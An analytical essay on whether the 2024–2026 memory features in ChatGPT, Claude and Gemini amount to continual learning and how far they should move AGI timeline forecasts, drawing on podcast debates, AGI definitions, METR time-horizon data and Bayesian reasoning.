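Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has answered Patel twice, first in July 2025 in the Big Technology Podcast episode *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), where Kantrowitz read him a passage from Patel's essay. Amodei asked listeners to imagine 10 million Nobel-level biologists who could not absorb any new information. He said they would be limited but would still make many breakthroughs.

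He also argued that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in principle prevented a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Two years earlier, reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle, until reinforcement learning largely solved it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had made a similar comparison in response to Patel's essay. The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't show that continual learning will be solved in the same way.

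The second time was in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel asked when an AI could match a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei described a system that would watch the old interviews, read the reactions online, study the history of edits and question Patel and his staff. It would get the six months of context mostly by reading, without having to be taught slowly.

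Amodei said this was already happening in programming. He rarely heard anyone complain that Claude Code lacked a year's experience at their company, because it could read the code. Patel objected that code acts as a written memory, which most jobs don't have. Amodei replied that the example still showed that reading could replace months of learning when the information was available.

They are both right about this. The remaining question is how much of the work in other jobs is written down, and memory features bear on that more directly than on any other part of the argument. Gemini's access to email and photos, and ChatGPT's record of activity in selected apps, give a model more of the kind of written record that programmers already have. But a log of an editor's cuts doesn't include the editor's reasons for making them.

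Amodei called learning in the context window "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with learning on the job. He thought that combining it with broad training might still be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for millions of copies of a very capable AI. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two. His hunch, at about even odds, was that an AI editor as good as Patel's human editor would take one to three years, which means 2027 to 2029, compared with Patel's 2032.

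Patel was sceptical about longer context windows. He said they had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but had changed much less since, and that people reported models getting worse with very long texts. Amodei said these were engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on texts of up to a million tokens suggest that Amodei was at least partly right about the loss of quality.

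The amount of working data may be harder to deal with. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a window of 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) would need more than 40 terabytes for one user. Llama 3 is an old design, and newer models can store much less per token, but the storage required probably helps explain why ChatGPT and Claude work from a few pages of notes.

Amodei sells these models, so he has reason to play down their limits, but some people outside the large AI companies agree with him. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks simply scaling up current systems will produce something "indistinguishable" from human continual learning. It also quotes Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject and sets a higher standard. He says a true learner would gather its own training data from new experiences,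 work out what problem it was facing, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew.

### Retraining every night

Some forecasters expect companies to get around the problem by retraining models very often. In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. In the scenario, a company fine-tunes its model every week, then every day, using more and more data from real work. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research, so an advance that seemed likely in 2032 might come four years earlier.

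The software could then add notes to *m* during the day, and training at night could move some of their content into the weights, *w*. Jessy Lin, a founder of the memory startup Engram, expects something like this combination. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* asked her whether a separate database of memories fell short of true continual learning, she said the different tools would come together.

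A cheap way to do the nightly part is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*W* is one grid of weights inside the model, and *B* and *A* are two much thinner grids. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A company could store a separate *B* and *A* for each customer. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies just hadn't turned it into an easy feature.

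Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but would take an absurd number of notes to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. A job that needed larger changes might need its own full copy of the weights, and Patel explained in August 2026 why that would be expensive. A model runs efficiently only when many requests share the same weights at once, more than 2,400 by his estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. A person with a private copy might use over 100 times as much computing per request. A large company could send enough requests to run its own copy efficiently, so businesses would probably get models that learn this way well before individual ChatGPT users.

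Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks weights have to keep changing because the world is too complicated for any fixed model of it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he and Lin both have a commercial interest in the problem being solvable.

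### Did the memory launches change anyone's mind?

None of the four people who argued most about this pointed to a memory launch as a reason to change their timeline.

| Person | Discussed consumer memory features? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | No, only Claude Code's summaries and notes in general | Unchanged |
| Mowshowitz | Only "things like memory", in passing | No sign of a change |
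| Karpathy | Yes, ChatGPT's memory, as a crude first attempt | Much more impressed by coding agents |
| Amodei | Not in either answer to Patel | More specific about dates |

Transformer explained that Claude appeared to remember its users only because it could look up information in a separate database. It also reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected someone to solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In August, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development.

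Karpathy's views changed the most. In October 2025 he said that coding agents had been little help with his latest project. In early 2026 he said in the No Priors episode *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* that he had probably not typed a line of code since December. When agents failed, he now tended to blame his own setup, such as not giving them "a nice enough memory tool". That is much closer to Mowshowitz's position, since it implies that users can fix memory with better text. But Karpathy attributed the change to a jump in coding agents' abilities, and he did not say that continual learning had been solved.

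Patel's view had changed only slightly by February 2026. He rated models at perhaps 7 out of 10 for picking clips, compared with his earlier 5 for his podcast tasks in general, and he still hired people to pick clips. Mowshowitz called Patel "remarkably obsessed" with continual learning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, his review of that month's interview.

Patel's August essay suggests he thought memory features had made little difference, though ChatGPT had by then been building profiles of its users for 16 months. He wrote that customers could switch freely between AI models, since nothing stopped him from starting a software project with Codex and finishing it with Claude Code. He expected that to change once models learned from use, because leaving one would be like firing an employee with months of knowledge about the company.

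## How do definitions of AGI and published forecasts count memory?

A new memory feature should change an AGI forecast only if the forecaster's definition of AGI includes that kind of memory. Under the most detailed published definition, GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, although ChatGPT had been saving notes about its users for more than a year. Most published forecasts either set a standard that a stored user profile could not meet or measured something else, such as how much AI speeds up programming.

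### Ten points for long-term memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from about a century of ability tests. The test covers ten abilities, such as reasoning, general knowledge and visual processing, and each contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score" out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

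Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. The tests for it require the AI to answer in a new session, typically after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, without external tools such as internet search.

| What the AI must remember | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Links between sights, sounds and words | 2 | Put a name to a voice |
| Preferences and corrections | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
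| Procedures | 1 | Clean up a dataset using steps the user once explained |
| Stories | 1 | Explain a character's motives in a 3,000-word story |
| Films | 1 | Do the same for a film |
| Events | 1 | Recall which of two subjects the user raised first |
| Short sequences | 1 | Repeat a limerick or phone number |
| Sets | 1 | List 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy |
| Designs | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

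### Was ChatGPT's memory turned on?

ChatGPT could already do some of these things in 2025. It could save a note about the Oxford comma, and if Rehberger was right that its prompt held every message from about 40 recent chats, it could probably have repeated a phone number from two days earlier. On a generous count, this text memory might have earned six out of ten points, for preferences, procedures, stories, events, short sequences and sets. It would have been little help with voices, films or diagrams.

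A score of zero therefore suggests that the researchers either turned memory off or didn't count what it contributed. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, a ChatGPT setting, but neither their main text nor their appendix on memory storage mentions the memory feature. The ban on external tools doesn't show whether memory was off, because ChatGPT's model could read its saved notes without a tool.

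Six more points would have raised GPT-5's score only from 57% to 63%. The rebuilt memory of 2026 might do better, but nobody seems to have tested it. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a search found no scores for newer models. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score is a poor guide to current AI.

### Are notes and long contexts a workaround?

Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning that an AI uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They argue that rereading everything in a long context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They object that retrieval, which looks up facts in a database, hides the model's inability to reliably use what it learned in training and its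 lack of a memory of its own experience that grows over time. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights. They also warn that mistaking workarounds for real abilities can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

*A bad definition of AGI*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, questions why the test forbids retrieval but allows a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Writing out reasoning also uses a strength (writing) to make up for a weakness (logic). The post argues that if inefficiency and expense make something a workaround, then training a model is a workaround too.

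The post also objects to testing an AI with any of its parts turned off. It borrows an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which wolf-like creatures are as intelligent as people, but only in packs of four or five. Someone who tested each creature separately would conclude that the planet had no intelligent life. Similarly, an AI made up of a model and a separate memory might do everything a person can and still fail a test that removes the memory.

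The paper partly answers this by designing tests that try to isolate each ability, so that an AI can't compensate for lacking it. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) adds that relying on long contexts is impractical over weeks or months. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. But neither paper gives a clear rule for which parts of a system may stay on during a test. It would be better to leave everything on and write tests that an AI can't pass just by looking something up. For example, a tester could correct the AI's layout of a sales report, then check a week later whether it applies the lesson sensibly to slides.

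*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists validated these tests on humans, and that this validation can't show whether a machine takes them under comparable memory and tool conditions. People aren't allowed to use a notebook during a recall test, for example, though they usually have one at work.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a rival framework that also divides intelligence into ten abilities (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) describes learning as "acquiring new knowledge through experience and instruction" and memory, a separate ability, as "storing and retrieving information over time". The separation is useful, but a saved note could count as either, since telling an assistant about a new deadline is a kind of instruction. Google launched a competition to build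 tests for the framework.

### How much should a zero matter?

People who accept the zero score for memory storage can still disagree about how much it should lower the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests, as an illustration, weights of 14% for reasoning and 7% for memory storage. It also notes that the theory behind the AGI score treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while the score gives each a weight of 10%.

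*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that ordinary averages let strong abilities hide a missing one. It therefore also reports geometric means. For ten scores, the geometric mean is

*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes *G* zero, however good the other scores are. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten memory points, perhaps for remembering a user's preference, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its *G* would have risen from 0% to about 49%. *G* is a poor measure to rely on when a score is close to zero, because the decision to count or ignore one saved preference would change it this much.

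Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They say that an AI with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would be "functionally impaired", and they recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The *AI 2027* scenario treats learning as a change to a model's weights, so a better profile of each ChatGPT user would not count as a step in the scenario. According to *Perspectives on continual learning*, a LessWrong post about a survey of AI safety researchers, the scenario's leading model is being retrained daily by early 2027 and is in effect always learning.

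AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the scenario's forecasts, focusing mainly on programming. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

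They cited faster growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. They pointed to the popularity of Claude Code, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February, and gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research soon. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offered some form of memory to free users by then, but the update doesn't mention it.

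*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier and added two more ways to estimate them, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, *u*, is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the forecast,

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *u*₀ is today's uplift, *t* is the number of months from now, and *d* is how many months the extra speed takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

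Memory doesn't appear in this formula, but it could still affect the result. If good notes make a coding agent more useful, *u* will rise, even if no one attributes the increase to the notes, but remembering that a user likes pelicans would not change *u*.

### Forecasts that name continual learning

Khoja and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering could probably fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. They called memory storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, so a model must earn more than five of them to score above 95%.

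Two months later, in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 80% chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning by the end of 2028. The breakthrough they had in mind was an AI that learns from mistakes and written feedback over several weeks and generally doesn't repeat those mistakes. But they proposed to measure this by a score of at least 8 out of 10 on Hendrycks's memory tests. The tests of plain recall, which leave out preferences and procedures, are worth eight points in total. An AI could therefore reach the threshold by remembering stories, faces and phone numbers perfectly, without ever learning from a correction.

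Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a stricter question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* (LMArena ranks models by users' votes.) The question resolves yes only if a leading model available to the public updates its weights automatically during or after users' sessions and builds on earlier updates. The rules exclude retrieval and "conversation memory systems", so none of the memory features launched from 2024 to 2026 would count unless the company was also updating the model's weights. Weekly fine-tuning wouldn't count either.

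The market stood at 36% in an early version and 57% after its creator clarified the rules in January 2026. It had only about a dozen traders, so the change may not mean much.

An older question, Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, stood at 40% in autumn 2025. To resolve yes, it required a major conceptual advance that makes general language models better at learning from context, such as from mistakes during a task. An advance in using long contexts could therefore count as continual learning under this question, although Hendrycks and colleagues would call reliance on long contexts a workaround. A search of Metaculus, another forecasting platform, found no similar question.

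### What experts expected

*Perspectives on continual learning* surveyed researchers about continual learning, which it defined as lasting updates, made while an AI is in use, that efficiently give it new abilities without making it forget old ones. Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that AI agents with this ability would be widespread within three years. However, four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs would have it. On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

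The results include only nine people's answers, and the organisers call the survey "fairly low-effort", so it can't show what experts in general believe. The comments are more useful. Two people thought the definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes instructions for itself. Another said that AI companies might already be closer to continual learning than the organisers imagined, because agents inside those companies could use code and files to share what they had learned.

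*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on what AI still lacked as of September 2025, draws on interviews with experts. The institute mostly chose people who expected larger language models to be enough for AGI, but some of the experts still thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning.

UK AISI gives no date for continual learning but names signs to watch for, including models that adapt their own weights, especially in real products. It also lists LongMemEval, which tests recall from old chats, as a measure of how well models use context. A better memory feature could raise a LongMemEval score without any change to the model's weights.

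### Did anyone cite a memory launch?

Only one person cited a consumer memory feature as evidence of progress in the forecasts, market rules and expert reports above, or in the more than a dozen outside opinions collected by *Perspectives on continual learning*. This check covered only published reasons, so the launches of memory features may have influenced other forecasters who didn't mention them.

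The exception was a commentator who wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's memory "has gotten far better for me". They expected more context and more powerful models to produce something indistinguishable from continual learning, but didn't say the feature had changed their estimate of when AGI would arrive. Khoja and Hiscott quoted Altman saying "People want memory", but only to show that companies were working on the problem.

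People who became more optimistic about continual learning usually cited research or coding agents. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AGI may be closer than expected because of recent research on updating weights. Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills (reusable instructions for an agent) and context would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year.

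The policy analyst Dean Ball is the closest example of someone changing their mind because of a memory feature. In February 2026 he wrote that the latest coding agents had convinced him that continual learning was more tractable than he had realised. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier ones and found, for example, that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step two months before. Ball couldn't see why this wasn't a kind of on-the-job learning. The information was already in files on his computer, and the new model was good enough to find the relevant parts.

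## How far should a memory launch move a timeline estimate?

Most forecasters should have changed their AGI estimates by only a percentage point or so when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gained memory. Companies would probably have released these features by 2026 whether AGI was close or decades away, so the launches are weak evidence for either. Dean Ball had better reason to change his mind, because he had watched an agent do something he didn't expect.

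### Putting numbers on surprise

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. For a memory launch,

*LR* = *P*(launch if AGI is near) / *P*(launch if AGI is far)

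In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster in 2023 might give a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. If it will, they think the big chat assistants are 95% likely to have memory by the end of 2026. If it won't, they say 90%, because users dislike repeating themselves and a list of notes isn't hard to build. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The launches would therefore raise the forecaster's odds of AGI by the end of 2030 from 0.333 to 0.352, and the probability from 25% to 26%.

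Now suppose a company shows an assistant that joins an unfamiliar office and, after a month of ordinary corrections, does the job as well as a person who started the same day. The forecaster had thought this 40% likely by the end of 2026 if AGI was near and 5% likely if it was far. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the forecaster's probability that AGI is near to 73%.

| By the end of 2026 | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Ratio | New probability |
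|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants have memory | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 26% |
| They still have none | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 14% |
| An assistant has mastered a new job in a month | 40% | 5% | 8 | 73% |
| No assistant has done so | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 17% |

If no company had managed to launch memory by now, as in the second row, that would have been a much stronger reason to lengthen a timeline estimate than the launches are to shorten one.

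Some people were more surprised than this forecaster. Someone who believed in 2023 that any lasting memory needed a breakthrough might have put the chance of a launch at only 50% if AGI was far off. Their likelihood ratio would be 1.9, which raises a 25% estimate to 39%. But most of that increase should disappear once they learn that the feature stores text and gives it to an unchanged model, which required no breakthrough.

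The forecaster could also easily count the same evidence many times. The three companies had at least 23 dated launches and expansions of memory between February 2024 and August 2026. If the forecaster multiplied their odds by 1.06 for each one, they would end up at about 54%, even though they would have learned almost nothing after the first few launches. Each ratio has to take account of what has already happened. Once ChatGPT had memory, Google and Anthropic were very likely to add it too, however far off AGI was.

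### Why the launches came when they did

A launch date is weaker evidence of AI progress because companies didn't necessarily release memory as soon as their models could use it. Memory mainly requires a model to write a short note and read it back later, which ChatGPT could do by February 2024. After that, launch dates depended largely on factors other than this ability.

Because of cost, OpenAI held back ChatGPT's rebuilt memory from free users until it had cut the computing required to about a fifth. Chat histories also keep growing, so there is more to process every month even if nobody new signs up.

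Privacy law probably explains why OpenAI left most of Europe out of the April 2025 launch, as Johann Rehberger guessed. A weaker model can't be the reason, because subscribers in Berlin and Boston were using much the same models. Google later left most of Europe out of its Personal Intelligence beta too. Someone who dated the arrival of AI memory by when they first got the feature would have picked a later date in Berlin than in Boston, for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

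Competition seems to have affected the timing as well. Google relaunched Gemini's use of past chats two days after Claude gained chat search. OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory for past chats the day after Google announced Personal Intelligence, and Anthropic gave memory to free users four days after Google let free users draw on their past chats. With so many launches, a few would fall close together by chance. But a company with a feature nearly ready can choose when to announce it, even though two days is too short to build one.

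The companies also wanted different products. Anthropic's choice to begin with search instead of a prewritten profile is weak evidence about whether Claude could have written such a profile a year earlier.

### Did the most capable company ship first?

OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024. Google followed after nine months and Anthropic after 18. If launch order tracked ability, Anthropic's models should have been well behind during that time.

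METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its example of a current frontier model. Claude's first feature for using past chats came almost five months later.

Anthropic's memory changes didn't coincide with its model releases either. It released at least nine new models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, while Claude's memory was a daily summary. The models improved a great deal in that time, but the memory design stayed the same until Anthropic switched to topic entries two weeks before launching Opus 5.

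Three companies are far too few to calculate a correlation. But a forecaster who ranked them by memory launches in early 2025 would have put Anthropic last, which would have been badly wrong.

### A better measure of progress

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

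This weakens the argument that AI needs to keep updating its weights to do long tasks. A person who spends 27 hours on a task, more than three working days, learns a lot along the way. They might read unfamiliar code on Monday, discover on Tuesday that their first approach was wrong, and use both lessons on Wednesday. As far as anyone has reported, the models do the equivalent with fixed weights, keeping what they find in the context window or in files. If fixed weights had limited them to an hour or two of useful learning, the time horizon should have stalled. Some of the learning that sceptics expected to require a change in *w* can evidently be stored in *m* instead.

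Dwarkesh Patel's standard was a video editor with six months' experience, or roughly 1,000 working hours. Going from 27 hours to 1,000 takes 5.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, 1,000 hours would come in the middle of 2028.

That calculation compares two different things. For its original paper, METR timed people who had the relevant expertise but were new to the tasks, which researchers had set. A model with a 1,000-hour horizon could do a project that takes a skilled outsider six months. That would be remarkable, but the model still might not have the judgement an editor develops by working on one podcast for six months.

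The exact number of hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found in data on 228 tasks and 26 models that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend look less impressive, but it matters less for the rise since March 2025, which started from a time horizon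 of about an hour.

### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

The more serious objection is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, so companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

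METR included some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research organisation Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried models on its own everyday work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. When asked to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one.

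That failure closely matches Patel's complaint. The model had the examples and still didn't pick up what they had in common, so a memory feature that saved them would probably not have helped. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the criticism further with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data implied and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks people give agents at work may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Real work also depends on background that a test supplies in its instructions, so missing context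 may explain part of the gap. If so, better memory would help to close it.

Forecasters have still responded to these measurements. In August 2025, four months after ChatGPT began using past chats, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress might bring an 8-hour time horizon by then. Instead, there was no large jump, and the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, somewhat faster than the 185 days of 2024.

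The researcher Tom Davidson reacted more strongly in November 2026, after METR reported that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. A chatbot could remember that a user's toddler likes jellyfish even if AGI were very far away, but a doubling of research speed would then be hard to explain.

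### The best case for the launches

There are still reasons to move a timeline estimate by more than one percentage point, and one is the falling cost of dreaming. Any system that learns from experience first has to process that experience, whether it then writes a note or adjusts its weights. Cheaper dreaming makes this step affordable for far more people, and it would also be useful for the nightly retraining that Daniel Kokotajlo expects.

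Choosing the right text is also part of the problem, especially if Dario Amodei is right that long contexts can replace much on-the-job learning. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle. Its software picked six memory entries before receiving the task, so the agent got the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it would have helped. Better selection could have nearly quadrupled that number without the agent learning anything new.

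Lorica also describes an older model that saved 413 memory files and a newer one that kept just 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out what it could already see. This suggests that good memory is partly a result of having a good model. A forecaster who already tracks model improvement through METR's results and many others therefore gets little extra information from a better memory feature.

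The most interesting possibility is that the notes become training material. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training models with reinforcement learning to use a fixed set of good notes raised their accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The trained models also beat frontier models that had the same notes, and kept their advantage when the notes changed. Engram has a commercial interest in this result.

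Here *m* and *w* improve together, because the notes give the model something to practise on and the training makes later notes more useful. A popular assistant constantly produces this practice material, since each example needs only a stored note, a later question, and a user who is satisfied or annoyed with the answer. In that case the launches could help cause faster progress, even though they were weak evidence of it when they happened.

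Suppose the forecaster from earlier accepts all of this and lowers, from 90% to 80%, the chance that the launches would happen if AGI were far off. The ratio becomes 1.19, and the estimate goes from 25% to 28%.

### What would be stronger evidence?

A good test of learning needs a comparison. Lorica suggests running an agent beside an identical copy whose memory is wiped after every task. Let *a* be the success rate of the agent that remembers and *b* that of the wiped copy. The amount learned over a series of tasks is then

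*L* = (*a*_late − *b*_late) − (*a*_early − *b*_early)

Suppose the agent with memory goes from 50% to 75%, while the wiped copy goes from 48% to 55% because the later tasks happen to be easier. The first agent's lead grows from 2 points to 20, so *L* is 18 points. Someone who watched only the first agent would have put *L* at 25 points.

Researchers have started to build tests like this. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 subtasks and compares agents that carry skills forward with agents that do each subtask separately. It arranges the subtasks by difficulty and by how reusable the skills are, an order that favors the agent, as Ye and colleagues found when they shuffled WebArena. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) builds hidden rules into its tasks that a model could not have picked up in training, because a stronger model might otherwise score higher without learning anything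 during the test. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and lets agents save other material between tasks, so it can measure note-taking but not learning in the weights.

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and reasonable people would set some of them differently. Writing them down in advance makes it harder to decide later that a minor change, such as a new settings page, was a breakthrough.

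| What to look for | Threshold | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experience that builds up | On 500 varied tasks in random order, *L* is at least 15 points between the first 100 and the last 100, averaged over three runs | In Ye and colleagues' shuffled test, the agent with notes did 4.5 points worse than the one without |
| Learning from one correction | Over four weeks, the assistant repeats a corrected mistake less than 10% of the time and misapplies the correction less than 5% of the time | Gemini's steakhouse suggestion, a week after the user's correction |
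| Mastering a new job | After 20 working days, managers who don't know which is which prefer the assistant's work to a new employee's at least half the time | No published trial of this kind |
| Better judgement through feedback | With the same model throughout, a month of feedback brings at least half of Epoch's work tasks up to 100% of its standard | 65% on average, without the month of feedback |
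| Weights that learn safely | Thirty daily updates raise success on a customer's own tasks by 10 points and lower general test scores by no more than 1 point | No major assistant is known to do this for individual users |
| Learning through practice | Over ten attempts, a model improves as much as the median person on at least eight of ten unfamiliar games | Close to human improvement on one game |

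The last row is a recent result. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers. A forecaster who thought this result was twice as likely by now if AGI was near as it would be otherwise should go from 25% to 40%, about fifteen times as far as the memory launches moved them. They might reasonably choose a smaller ratio, because this is a single game with written rules, whereas a new employee usually has to work out an office's rules from other people's reactions.
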